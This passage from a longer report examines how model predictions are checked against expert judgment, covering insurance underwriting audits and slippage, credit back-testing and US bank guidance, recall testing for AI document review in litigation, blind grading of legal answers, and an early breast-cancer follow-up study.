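Until enough death claims arrive, life insurers can check a model by putting a random sample of applicants through full underwriting and counting how often the result differs from the model's. Lenders can check a model against real outcomes much earlier because loan defaults happen sooner than death claims.

### Why death claims arrive too late

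Accelerated underwriting replaces blood tests and examinations with data such as the applicant's answers, prescription history and driving record. According to Gen Re's *Individual Life Next Gen Underwriting Survey* (2025), which covered 30 US insurers, 59% of applications were eligible for accelerated underwriting, up from 42% in 2021. The median decision took 7 days, compared with 22 for traditional underwriting.

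Munich Re says most programmes began in 2017 or 2018 with few policies, and their customers tend to be young and healthy, so few have died. Suppose an insurer assumes that one policyholder in 1,000 will die each year, and the true death rate is 12% higher. The insurer would need a group with about 560 expected deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 50,000 policies, reaching that number would take about 11 years, or somewhat less because the death rate rises with age.

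### How the two audits work

A *random holdout* is an application that qualifies for the shortened review but that the insurer picks at random for the full one:

1. The applicant answers health questions, and the insurer collects its data.
2. The insurer's rules and models accept the applicant without tests and assign a risk class.
3. A random draw selects the applicant.
4. The applicant gives blood and urine samples and has an examination, and an underwriter assigns a class from the full file.
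5. The insurer records both classes and bases its offer on the second.

Munich Re's *Random holdouts* advises selecting holdouts only after the second step, so that the sample contains only people the programme would have accepted. It recommends several hundred to 1,000 holdouts a year. Their purpose is to measure the programme, not to catch individual bad risks, most of which an insurer will miss if it tests only a small random share of applicants. In Gen Re's survey, insurers held out 9% on average.

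In a *post-issue audit*, the insurer requests a doctor's report or electronic health records for a random sample of policyholders after issuing their policies on the accelerated class. An underwriter then works out which class those records would have justified. If someone concealed a serious illness, the insurer may cancel the policy. Insurers also audit suspicious cases, such as those from an agent with a poor record, but these targeted audits cannot show how the whole programme performs.

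### From two classes to one percentage

Each audited applicant now has two classes. The insurer enters them in a table with one row for each accelerated class and one column for each full-underwriting class, including "declined". It gives each class an expected mortality from past experience and calculates

slippage = (total expected mortality using the full-underwriting classes) / (total using the accelerated classes) − 1

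Here is an example with invented numbers, in which every applicant starts with the same assumed mortality:

| Full underwriting compared with the accelerated class | Share of applicants | Mortality relative to the assumption | Effect on slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 81% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Better | 6% | 0.85 | −0.9 points |
| Somewhat worse | 10% | 1.25 | +2.5 points |
| Much worse, or declined | 3% | 3.00 | +6.0 points |

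The slippage is 7.6%, and most of it comes from 3% of the applicants. An audit of 1,000 people would find about 30 such cases, but chance could easily make it 20 or 40, which would shift the estimate to roughly 5% or 10%. PartnerRe reached a similar conclusion by simulating groups of 1,000 lives. In one scenario, the insurer's remaining profit margin ranged from 4% to 1% between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

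### What Munich Re found

Munich Re collected audit results on more than 33,000 people from 30 US programmes, with application dates from 2013 to 2023. It left out programmes with fewer than 50 audited cases. Across both methods, the audit confirmed the accelerated class in 81% of cases. A follow-up article, Munich Re's *Misclassification reasons driving mortality slippage in accelerated underwriting*, separates the two:

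| | Random holdouts | Post-issue audits |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes (four supplied both) | 16 | 18 |
| Same class | 77% | 86% |
| Estimated slippage | 12% | 15% |

Post-issue audits agreed with the programmes more often than holdouts did but still produced a higher slippage estimate, because the disagreements they found were more serious. Medical records show past illness and substance abuse that blood and urine tests miss, findings that often lead an underwriter to decline the applicant. Holdouts find more small differences, such as raised cholesterol. They are also better at identifying smokers, since insurance laboratories test for traces of nicotine and doctors may not know that a patient smokes. Of the confirmed tobacco users in the data, 40% had not disclosed their tobacco use.

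The auditors' aims also differ, since underwriters who review a policy after issue mostly look for reasons to downgrade it. Underwriters found applicants who deserved a better class nine times as often in holdouts as in post-issue reviews, and each such finding lowers the slippage estimate.

Holdouts also change how applicants behave. People disclose more when they expect a test, which the Society of Actuaries (2019) calls the *sentinel effect*. Holdouts preserve some of this effect because any applicant might be tested. However, some applicants withdraw when they are selected, and the median withdrawal rate in an earlier Munich Re survey was 10%. If the 90% who stay have a slippage of 12%, and the 10% who leave would have died at 1.42 times the assumed rate, the slippage for everyone selected would be 15%, the same as in the post-issue audits. Withdrawals alone could explain the gap, although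 some people surely leave only because they dislike needles or delay.

Slippage tended to rise over the years, and did so in more than half of the programmes Munich Re could track over time. It was higher for older applicants, whose risk classes depend more on the missing tests.

Newer figures are similar. In Gen Re's 2025 survey, 66% of the insurers that answered put their slippage between 6% and 15%, but 21% of those asked about pricing did not allow for it in their prices. The insurers estimated these figures themselves, so the survey does not independently confirm Munich Re's result. Munich Re, Gen Re, RGA and PartnerRe are reinsurers, which take on part of other insurers' risk for a fee and offer them advice or monitoring tools. They have a reason to present slippage as a problem that needs their help, although they also pay some of the claims if they underestimate it.

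### When full underwriting is wrong

Full underwriting is itself a forecast of when people will die, but the slippage formula treats it as correct. In the invented example, if the model was right about all the applicants whom full underwriting rated somewhat worse, the true slippage would be 5.1% instead of 7.6%, but the audit results would be the same.

The error can also make a model look better than it is. Munich Re reports that credit-based scores are among the main reasons a programme assigns a worse class than full underwriting does. The formula counts these cases as savings, on the assumption that the programme was too cautious. If poor credit signals a real risk that blood tests miss, those savings do not exist.

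RGA shows how much depends on assumptions when the two methods disagree about whom to accept. Take 1,000 applicants, again with invented numbers. Both methods accept 900 and reject 50, only the new method accepts another 20, and only the traditional method accepts the last 30. Suppose traditionally accepted applicants have an average mortality of 1, and declined applicants have an average mortality of 3. Insurers can treat the 30 in two ways:

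- **As ordinary accepted applicants.** The 920 people accepted by the new method then have an average mortality of (900 × 1 + 20 × 3) / 920 = 1.043, which is a slippage of 4.3%.
- **As bad risks that traditional underwriting missed.** Their mortality is then 3, which leaves the 900 with an average of 0.933. The new method's average is (900 × 0.933 + 20 × 3) / 920 = 0.978, an improvement of 2.2%.

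The same decisions can therefore make the new method look harmful or beneficial. *Assessing Mortality Impact of Digital Underwriting Evidence* (Hu, Pickett and Waas, 2025) gives slippage as a range for this reason. However, both calculations assume that traditional underwriting was right about the 20 people whom only the new method accepted.

That assumption is crude, because declined applicants vary widely in risk. PartnerRe's *Surprise Findings* examined deaths among people with test results bad enough for an insurer to decline them. A very high level of one liver enzyme implied more than 18 times the normal death rate in the first year, while a body mass index of 50 or more implied about five times. Other results were only just bad enough for the applicant to be declined. A model that correctly accepts only the mildest of these cases would still be judged as if they had the average mortality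 of all declined applicants.

### How insurers could find out which was right

The simplest remedy is to separately record the cases where the model and full underwriting disagree, and follow them. Insurers normally don't track applicants they decline, but death records also cover people without policies. Suppose several insurers pooled records on 1,000 applicants whom their models accepted but full underwriting rated at three times the assumed mortality. If the assumed rate is one death per 1,000 a year, about four deaths in four years would support the models, and about 12 would support full underwriting.

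Small disagreements take far longer to settle. If full underwriting had rated the same 1,000 people only 25% worse, the expected numbers of deaths after four years would be four and five, which are too close to tell apart. To settle it, insurers would need a group with roughly 130 expected deaths, such as 10,000 people followed for about 13 years.

An insurer could also choose some disagreement cases at random and issue those policies on the model's terms. Otherwise, the claims data may be skewed, because people who receive a worse offer may buy elsewhere, and those who accept it may be the ones who know they are ill. In an illustration from RGA, a 35-year-old man buys a 20-year, $250,000 policy in the best non-smoking class when full underwriting would have put him in the standard class. The extra expected claims have a present value of $69, so issuing 1,000 such policies would cost about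 $69,000. Accepting people with serious undisclosed illnesses would cost far more. The cheapest disagreements to test also take the longest to settle, because the difference in expected claims is small.

A quicker but weaker option is to improve the reference standard. Munich Re asked underwriters to assess more than 800 files with and without electronic health records. Adding the records raised the share of accelerated decisions from 68% to 79%, but it turned 4% of cases from an offer into a decline and sent another 8% to an underwriter. Combining records with blood tests would catch more hidden illness than either does alone. But this approach would still compare the model with underwriters' opinions, and the underwriters might miss the same things the model does.

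### Checking credit models against defaults

Many borrowers who default do so within a few years, so a bank can often check a credit model while it is still in use. In *back-testing*, the bank compares the model's forecasts with what happened in a period its developers did not use to build it. If a model forecasts that 4% of 5,000 loans will default within a year, the bank expects 200 defaults, and the actual number would usually fall between about 173 and 227 by chance alone. If 260 loans default, the bank needs an explanation. The model may be wrong, or a recession may have hurt many borrowers at once.

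Banks can also run a new model beside the old one, recording what the new model would have decided while the old one continues to make the decisions. If the new model would have refused 400 loans that the old one approved, the bank can check whether those 400 defaulted more often than the other approved loans. It can't check whether applicants whom only the new model would have approved would have repaid, because they never received loans (the selective-labels problem).

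In their 2011 guidance on models, US bank regulators told banks to investigate differences between a model and a benchmark, but not to assume that the model was at fault, because "the benchmark itself is an alternative prediction" (reproduced by the federal deposit insurer, FDIC, 2024). The life insurers' slippage formula does assume that the model is at fault.

Approving some refused applicants at random can supply the missing outcomes. In the earlier lending example, the records could not show whether 25% or 4% of the 800 refused applicants would have defaulted. If the bank lent to 100 of them chosen at random, it would see about 25 defaults in the first case and four in the second. Small loans would limit the bank's losses, though borrowers might default on them less often than on larger ones.

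### Do loan officers' overrides help?

A bank can log each override, the reason for it and how the loan turned out. Suppose a model recommends refusing a group of applicants because it predicts that 15% of them will default. Loan officers approve 200 of them anyway, and only 16 (8%) default. The officers may have picked out the better borrowers, or the model may have overestimated the default rate for the whole group.

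To find out, the bank could approve another 200 applicants from the group at random. If about 30 of them default, the officers had information that the model lacked. If about 16 default, the officers added nothing, and the bank should correct the model. Officers also override the model by refusing applicants it would approve. Those refusals leave no repayment record, so to check them the bank would have to grant a random few of the loans.

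In the 2011 guidance, regulators treated overrides as a sign that a model has limitations, and advised revising the model if overrides were frequent or consistently improved its results. However, officers who fail to recognise correct but unfamiliar advice also produce many overrides, and revising the model to suit these officers would make it worse. The outcomes of overrides therefore matter more than their number. The regulators also warned that people are less likely to challenge results that benefit them, so an officer whose pay depends on lending volume might question a model's refusals much more than its approvals.

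The guidance contains no figures on how well loan officers' overrides perform. A rough comparison is the bail study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in which most judges' overrides were no better than random. Loan officers may do better because they can interview applicants about their income and later see who repaid, or worse if they have sales targets. A bank therefore needs data on its own officers' overrides.

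### The US bank guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, federal regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law.

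SR 26-2 divides validation into three parts. A bank reviews the model's design, data and assumptions (conceptual soundness), compares its output with what later happened, for instance by back-testing (outcomes analysis), and monitors whether it still works as customers, products and markets change. Validation normally comes before first use. If a bank needs the model urgently, it should tell those affected about the limitations and consider controls such as restricted use or closer monitoring.

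Outcomes analysis is the most useful of the three for unfamiliar advice, because it can show that a surprising forecast was correct. Reviewers who examine a model's design may judge it harshly because its logic looks strange to them. Where theory is less practical, SR 26-2 allows banks to rely on other assessments, such as comparisons with other models. It also advises testing expert judgment against outcomes when a model depends heavily on that judgment.

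The 2011 guidance advised banks to review each model at least once a year and to analyse overrides. SR 26-2 instead lets banks decide how often to review models and does not mention overrides. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions, because both are new and changing quickly. It still covers other AI models, such as a machine-learning model that estimates the chance of default, but not a language model that reads a business plan and recommends a loan. Banks must decide for themselves how to control such a system. They can log its recommendations and compare them with later defaults, but the vendor may have changed the system by the time the loans mature.

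In November 2026, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for what it calls "super intelligence", a term that covers AI in general. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, including those that banks use for credit decisions. Its main principle is to base controls on the harm a failure could cause, not on the system's sophistication. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no new requirements for banks. The framework suggests monitoring rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. This suits underwriting, where a few bad cases can account for most of the loss.

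### What insurance supervisors are doing

In the US, states regulate insurance and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In 2026 the NAIC tested an AI Systems Evaluation Tool for regulators to examine how insurers use and govern AI. *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*, by Lawson, Goodwin and colleagues, reports that the pilot was to run from March to September. Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) reports that a new draft was due for public comment in September. NAIC minutes (2026) describe possible adoption at the autumn meeting.

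The ACLI, an industry group, asked the regulators to exclude from the tool any algorithm that does not make decisions on its own. Minutes from the NAIC (2026) record that the working group refused because such algorithms still influence people's decisions. The tool can therefore cover a model that only advises an underwriter.

Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reports that California's insurance department asked insurers in November how they use AI. In December, Connecticut proposed requiring ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims, and a way for insurers to halt unauthorised AI actions (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). Regularly testing a life insurer's model against full underwriting could show that the model has deteriorated or that applicants have learned to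 hide more, but not which method is right when the two disagree.

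## Sampling and blind expert review in legal work

Lawyers judge a document review by having a second person read a sample of the documents again. They rely on this because no later event shows who was right, whereas a life insurer may eventually learn from death claims whether its model or its underwriters were right. The result depends on which documents the lawyers sample and what the second reader knows about them.

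### Estimating what a review missed

A large lawsuit can involve millions of documents, so lawyers use *technology-assisted review* (TAR). In its most common form, a model ranks documents by how likely they are to be responsive, people read and label the highest-ranked ones, and the model learns from each decision. The team stops when new batches contain few responsive documents, and nobody reads the rest. Generative AI tools don't need this training. A lawyer describes what counts as responsive, and a language model labels each document and gives its reasons.

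People are poor at guessing how much they have missed. In a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron, experienced searchers stopped when they believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found only 20%, as O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, recount. Lawyers therefore often draw an *elusion sample*, which is a random sample of the documents that nobody read. If reviewers coded *R* documents as responsive, *U* documents remain unread, and a share *e* of the sample turns out to be responsive, then

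estimated recall = *R* / (*R* + *U* × *e*)

The formula assumes that people coded every document they read correctly. Douglas Forrest, a discovery consultant, shows how much this can matter in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. His invented example has five million documents:

| Group | Documents | Sampled | Responsive in the sample | Estimated responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
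| Read and coded responsive | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Read and coded not responsive | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

The elusion sample alone gives a recall of 250,000 / (250,000 + 80,000), or 76%. A *stratified sample*, which draws from all three groups and scales each result to its group's size, gives 225,000 / (225,000 + 300,000 + 80,000), or 37%. The usual margin of error does not reflect this difference, since chance in the elusion sample would move the first estimate only between about 70% and 81%.

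Most of the gap comes from Forrest's assumption that reviewers wrongly rejected 40% of the documents they coded as not responsive. If they had wrongly rejected 5%, recall would be 66%. An elusion sample is therefore a reasonable test when the reviewers are accurate, but it doesn't measure their accuracy.

It also works badly when responsive documents are rare. Suppose a team finds 4,000 responsive documents and leaves four million unread, and a sample of 2,000 unread documents contains no responsive ones. The estimated recall is 100%. But that sample is also compatible with a rate of up to about 0.15%, which would mean 6,000 missed documents and a true recall of 40%.

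### Elusion tests compared with blind review

O'Halloran and colleagues compared the two methods during a real lawsuit over the collapse of an Irish insurer. Ten barristers reviewed 169,000 documents in ten subject categories, once with a leading commercial tool and once with a rival. For six categories, an independent reviewer then read a stratified sample without knowing how anyone had coded the documents. The barristers also ran elusion tests on documents the commercial tool had discarded, and two other reviewers judged the same samples.

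| Category | Recall from elusion test, original reviewers | Same sample, different reviewers | Recall from blind stratified test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 65% |
| 3 | 89% | 98% | 69% |
| 4 | 40% | 54% | 54% |
| 5 | 40% | 32% | 24% |
| 7 | 67% | 93% | 42% |
| 9 | 91% | 40% | 55% |

The original reviewers' elusion tests overstated recall in five of the six categories, by 16 to 36 percentage points. The exact size of the error is uncertain, because *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, a companion paper on the same project by Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, reports blind results of 73% for category 1 and 88% for category 3. With those figures, the elusion test was almost right for category 3.

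Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack worked on both papers and developed the rival tool, which had the higher recall in all six categories. The legal team also wanted to use that tool and had to persuade a court that it was no worse than the commercial one. These interests matter most for the comparison between the tools, but Grossman was not neutral about the tests either, because she had written an influential court protocol that uses stratified sampling.

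In the Redgrave study of 2026, the conventional workflow's elusion sample contained no responsive documents, so the software reported 100% recall. When the expert read a random sample of the whole collection without seeing any labels, recall was 64%. The gap of 36 percentage points equals the largest in the Irish project. According to the study, as quoted by ACEDS, contract reviewers can code a responsive document as not responsive, which removes it from the production and also trains the model on a wrong label. An elusion sample cannot detect this error because it covers only unread documents. Cormack and Grossman found that junior reviewers had rejected 34% of the documents the expert considered responsive, which suggests that such errors account for nearly all of the missing 36%.

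The generative tool's recall of 88% and precision of 29% came from the same blind sample. That sample contained only 73 responsive documents, so the ranges from sampling error alone are roughly 78% to 93% for the AI's recall and 53% to 74% for the conventional workflow's. According to Keeling, about 1% of the documents the AI set aside were responsive, compared with 3% for the conventional workflow. The AI review took 18 hours of lawyers' time, and the conventional review took a team of 24 a total of 1,123 hours.

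The 18 hours do not include reading everything the AI flagged. At the rate found in the sample, the AI would have flagged about 10,000 of the 45,004 documents, most of them wrongly. At the pace O'Halloran and colleagues assume, 300 documents a day, one reviewer would need about 34 working days to check them, which is still far less time than the conventional review.

Several of those involved in the study benefit from its result. Relativity makes both the generative tool and the older software it beat, and distributes the study as independent research in *Putting Gen AI to the Test*. Keeling, who led the study, has worked with vendors to create or test generative AI applications, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *GenAI and Its Implications on the Legal Field*. Cimplifi, which supplied the human reviewers, also sells AI-assisted review. It states in *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI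 Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) that the reviewers did not know they were part of a study, which makes it less likely that they worked unusually hard or carelessly.

### Blind re-review of disagreements

Many tests of AI review still use the first reviewer's labels as the reference standard. In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, lawyers compared the same generative tool with human reviewers on 1,600 documents from a past case. The tool's recall was 89% and its precision 85% in a pre-publication excerpt, and 83.9% and 84.7% in the published version. In both versions, about 15% of the documents that the AI flagged counted as its mistakes because a person had rejected them, though some of those rejections may have been the person's mistakes.

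A second expert can help to find out which, provided that they do not know who gave which label:

1. Draw documents at random from both kinds of disagreement, those that only the AI called responsive and those that only the first reviewer did. Add some on which the two agreed.
2. Remove all labels and AI explanations, and shuffle the documents.
3. Have an expert who has not seen them code each one from the written definition of responsiveness.
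4. Only then show the expert the arguments for each label, and record every change of mind separately.

Suppose a second expert reads 150 documents that the AI flagged and the first reviewer rejected, and calls 45 of them responsive (30%). The expert also reads 150 documents that both the AI and the first reviewer rejected, and calls six responsive (4%). The 4% is how often a fresh reader would call any rejected document responsive. Because 30% is so much higher, the AI must be detecting something that the first reviewer often missed. But the AI may not have been right about exactly those 45 documents, or wrong about the other 105, because the second expert may share the first reviewer's blind spots.

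The Redgrave expert's second look at 151 disagreements had no such comparison group. He changed ten labels to responsive and, Cameron reports, another six to "borderline". But he knew the AI disagreed with him, and he might have changed some of those labels anyway if he had simply reread the documents. Cameron suggests repeating the experiment in both directions, with an independent expert to judge the changes.

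#### How an earlier label influences the second reader

Reviewers of an elusion sample know that every document in it is supposed to be irrelevant. Harbison and colleagues argue that, consciously or not, they apply a stricter standard than they did in the main review, because each responsive document they find lowers the reported recall.

One category in the Irish project had an ambiguous definition, and the two elusion tests put the commercial tool's recall there at 98% and 100%. Yet reviewers using that tool had found about 4,900 relevant documents, while those using the rival tool had found about 5,400 before their review ended early. If everyone had used the same definition, the commercial tool's recall could not have been above 91%. Harbison and colleagues believe the ambiguity allowed readers to justify rejecting almost every document in the elusion sample.

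Using different readers did not solve the problem. In three of the six categories in the table above, the new pair's estimate was higher than the original reviewers', which made it even more flattering in two of those three. New readers have no earlier decisions to defend, but they still know what to expect from a sample made up entirely of discards. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, therefore build blind assessments into the review itself, instead of leaving them to a final test that everyone recognises as one.

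The same problem affects unfamiliar advice outside law. A senior doctor who rereads a scan knowing that a colleague called it normal has been told what to expect, and so has an underwriter who rechecks a file marked "declined". Supervisors usually review overrides knowing the first decision, so their review is a weak test of whether the AI was right.

### How far experts agree

A blind second reading is still only an opinion. In the Irish project, pairs of barristers received the same briefing at the same time and coded some of the same documents. The barristers agreed on 56% to 97% of these shared documents, depending on the category. Solicitors who knew the case well checked five of the reviews and disagreed with the barristers about as often as the barristers disagreed with each other.

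Many of the disagreements were large. When barristers used a four-step scale from "strongly agree" to "not relevant" for three categories, they differed by at least two steps on 11% to 20% of the documents. In another review, four barristers who had reached the 35th batch marked 3%, 25%, 59% and 100% of the documents in their batches as relevant. Harbison and colleagues say reviewers with unusual results had sometimes lost track of the definition of relevance, but in many cases they were not strictly wrong and had come to understand it differently.

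A simple percentage can exaggerate how well experts agree, because two people will often agree by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The 97% agreement in the Irish project could be slightly or far better than chance, depending on the share of documents coded as relevant. With one tool, reviewers coded 98% of the documents in that category as relevant. Two people who each marked 98% of documents relevant at random would agree 0.98² + 0.02² = 96% of the time, so 97% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.23. With the other tool, reviewers coded 34% as relevant, so chance agreement would be 55% and 97% agreement would give a kappa of 0.93.

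Even a high kappa shows only that experts apply the same standard. If they all overlook the same kind of evidence, they will agree in rejecting the AI's correct advice. A low kappa is more informative, because it means that one expert's disagreement with the AI is weak evidence that the AI is wrong.

### What courts accept

US courts generally let the party that holds the documents choose how to search them, as long as the method is reasonable. Disputes over testing therefore tend to arise when the parties negotiate a review protocol, or when the receiving party suspects that documents are missing.

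The best-known protocol comes from *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a price-fixing case in Illinois. Grossman wrote the protocol in January 2018 as special master, an expert the court appointed to help manage the case. It requires a stratified sample of 500 documents coded responsive, 500 coded not responsive and 2,000 unread, the same sizes as in Forrest's example.

Two later courts followed the Broiler Chicken method. One was the District of New Jersey, in the *Insulin Pricing* litigation (No. 23-md-3080). eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) reports that the parties disagreed about how Express Scripts, which manages drug benefits, should train, stop and test its technology-assisted review. On 11 April 2025, Magistrate Judge Singh rejected the company's plan to rely on an elusion sample. She was reluctant to impose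 the other side's metrics, but she feared "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations" and ordered the Broiler Chicken method.

The other case concerns passengers' claims of sexual assault against Uber. ACEDS reports that the court refused to let Uber test its review with an elusion sample alone and required samples of the same three sizes. The article mistakenly gives this order the docket number of the insulin case. The correct number is 23-md-03084, in the Northern District of California (Cisneros, 2024, *Order Resolving Outstanding ESI Protocol Disputes*). Forrest has advised the plaintiffs' lawyers in both cases, and plaintiffs usually gain from stricter tests.

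In *Schulte v. LinkedIn* (No. 22-cv-00237, Northern District of California), by contrast, subscribers who accuse LinkedIn of monopolising a market learned that it would narrow its files with 25 search strings and then use Relativity's generative tool to decide which documents were responsive. People would check samples of each type of decision. The subscribers asked for estimates of elusion, the error rate and the number of human reviewers doing the checks.

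Magistrate Judge Beeler refused the plaintiffs' request on 30 June 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026), though other law firms date the decision to 1 July. She treated the tool as a form of technology-assisted review (TAR) and imposed no additional requirements. LinkedIn had complied with an existing order that required it only to disclose its use of TAR. To get more, the plaintiffs had to show a "specific deficiency" in LinkedIn's production, and the size of the collection, 204,444 documents, did not count as one.

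Peck (2026), in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, calls this the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final decisions on responsiveness. But he notes that the plaintiffs never challenged that use. The court therefore did not decide how accurate the tool was or whether LinkedIn's own checks were adequate.

The requirement to show a specific deficiency is hard for the receiving party to meet. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) interprets it as requiring evidence that responsive material is missing, but the metrics the plaintiffs wanted are one of the main ways to discover that. Forrest suggests other ways, such as looking for attachments that an email mentions but the other side never produced, unexplained gaps in dates, or documents that appear in public filings but not in the production.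 These methods find conspicuous omissions but are unlikely to expose an innocuous-looking email that only an unusually perceptive reviewer would have recognised as responsive.

These decisions do not necessarily conflict. In the *Insulin Pricing* and Uber passenger cases, the parties were still arguing over the testing protocol, whereas LinkedIn had already met the terms of an order that required little. A party that wants blind stratified testing should therefore ask for it early. In a separate case against Uber, the Federal Trade Commission asked to raise the recall target from 75% to 85%. eDiscovery Today (2026) reports that Judge Hixson refused because the production deadline was 11 days away. However, he found merit in the agency's request for a random sample of the training documents that Uber had marked not responsive. Such a sample lets the opponent look for errors that elusion tests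 miss.

Practice remains unsettled. In litigation involving the payments company Zelis, the parties were still disputing how to validate technology-assisted review (TAR) in July 2026, according to their *Joint Progress Report* (2026). The Law Gazette reports that a working group in England is considering a best-practice guide to AI in disclosure.

### Errors that recall and precision miss

Some critics believe that even a perfect stratified test would measure the wrong thing. At a 2026 legal technology conference, Peck played the judge in a mock hearing and ruled that generative review was defensible based on its recall and precision. Cameron, in *Legalweek's GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded*, replies that these figures measure whether the right documents reached the production set, but not whether the AI summarised them faithfully, gave sound reasons for withholding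 a privileged document, or directed lawyers to the right witnesses.

The objection is weaker for simple labels. If the AI mislabels an email because it misreads it, a blind expert can catch the error, and it will lower recall or precision. But a correct label can still rest on a misreading. Suppose an AI flags an email because it misreads a manager's refusal of an illegal payment as approval. The email is responsive either way, so the label counts as correct, but a lawyer who relies on the AI's explanation will misunderstand the case.

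Recall also counts every document equally. A review that finds 95 of 100 responsive documents has the same recall whether it missed five duplicate invoices or the five emails that would decide the case. Lawyers could reduce this problem by having the blind expert grade each document's importance, then reporting recall separately for the most important ones. That would need a much larger sample, because such documents are rare.

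Some evidence suggests that results become less consistent as the task requires more interpretation. Keeling and colleagues found that the generative tool did well at deciding whether a document was relevant but had more mixed results at identifying the legal issue. Cameron notes that the Redgrave study did not test summaries or chronologies, and that these have no yes-or-no answer key.

### Checking legal analysis and drafting

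A legal memo or draft argument makes many claims, and the easiest to check are those about its authorities. A lawyer can look up each cited case and check whether it exists, whether the quotation is accurate, whether a later decision has overturned it, and whether it supports the AI's point. The first two checks need almost no legal judgment, but the last can need a great deal. Cameron reports Grossman's point that a citation shows that the AI looked at the right document, but not that it understood the document correctly.

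Reading the cited cases can verify only part of a sound but novel argument. Suppose an AI argues that a duty courts have imposed on warehouse owners also applies to companies that store customers' data. A lawyer can confirm what every warehouse case decided, but no case can confirm the extension to data, because that step is new. The check is still useful because it removes invented or misread cases and leaves the lawyer with one question, whether the duty should extend to data. But a reviewer who requires direct authority for every conclusion will reject the argument. The check also does not reveal contrary cases that the AI left out, so someone has to search for those separately.

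#### Scoring against a rubric

A *rubric* is a list of things that a good answer should contain, with points for each. It makes grading more consistent and shows where an answer fell short, but whoever writes it usually bases it on the answer they expect. For example, if a client may have sued too late, a rubric might give three points for identifying the time limit, three for citing the leading case on it, two for applying that case and two for clear advice. Suppose an AI instead points out that a different statute gives the client a claim with no time limit. If that is correct, it is more valuable to the client than anything the rubric rewards, but it might earn only the two points for clarity.

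The graders could instead read a sample of anonymous answers before they settle the rubric, add any sound but unexpected route to the result, and then score all the answers again. They should do this before learning which answers came from an AI, or they may be tempted to adjust the rubric to favour or penalise the AI. A rubric can also give points for the quality of the reasoning, such as whether the answer deals with the best objection, without specifying the conclusion. This is fairer to novel arguments, but it brings back some of the disagreement between graders that the rubric was meant to remove.

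#### Blind grading by several lawyers

Blind grading hides who or what wrote each answer. The organisers have to give all the answers the same format, shuffle them, and have each lawyer score them independently. This keeps graders from marking advice down because they distrust AI, but they can still mark it down because it is unfamiliar.

Suppose five lawyers grade two answers out of ten. They give a conventional answer 6, 6, 7, 6 and 6, an average of 6.2. They give a novel one 3, 3, 4, 3 and 9, an average of 4.4. The novel answer also has the lower median, which would be the same if the 9 were a 3. The scores don't show whether the fifth lawyer was the only one who followed the argument or was taken in by it.

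Measures of agreement make the problem worse if organisers treat disagreement only as noise. Organisers might drop questions on which graders differ, or train the graders until their scores converge. Both steps raise kappa but tend to remove the cases in which one expert recognises something the others do not. It would be better to examine a question more closely when its scores vary widely. The organisers could ask the highest and lowest graders for written reasons and give these to another specialist who has not seen the scores. An AI critic could also look for the weakest step, as in the debate experiments described earlier, as long as a lawyer verifies its objections.

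#### Using decided cases as a test

Court rulings provide a firmer reference standard for some legal arguments than a panel's opinion does. Researchers could choose disputes in which a court accepted an argument that had surprised most lawyers at the time. They would give an AI only the material available before the ruling, mix its arguments with others, and have lawyers who do not know the case grade them all blind. If the graders consistently gave low marks to the arguments that later won, their scores would be a poor guide to novel arguments.

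Such a test has weaknesses. The AI may have read the ruling during training, so the disputes would have to be more recent than its training data. A court's decision also depends on the judge, the facts and the quality of the advocacy, and another court may later overturn it. Lawyers rarely file arguments they consider hopeless, so the test would include a surprising argument only if at least one lawyer had believed in it.

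## Follow-up studies and clinical trials in medicine

A patient whom an AI flagged and a doctor cleared may later fall ill, whereas no later event shows whether a lawyer labelled a document correctly. Researchers in medicine can therefore go back to old disagreements and count how often the AI turned out to be right. They can also run trials in which they randomly decide whether anyone acts on the AI's advice.

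### False alarms that later looked right

In the Norwegian study by Martiniussen and colleagues, radiologists reviewed images that AI models had correctly marked four years before breast cancer was diagnosed. They saw little in most of the images, and nothing at the cancer site in about half. Each model had marked only one image with an obvious sign that the original readers had missed.

Two years before diagnosis, the models marked the right place more often, in 35 of 43 cases and 35 of 47. The radiologists also saw more by then, but they still classed 31 and 29 of those images as normal or non-specific. This pattern fits a growing tumour, although some of the earliest marks may have been correct by luck.

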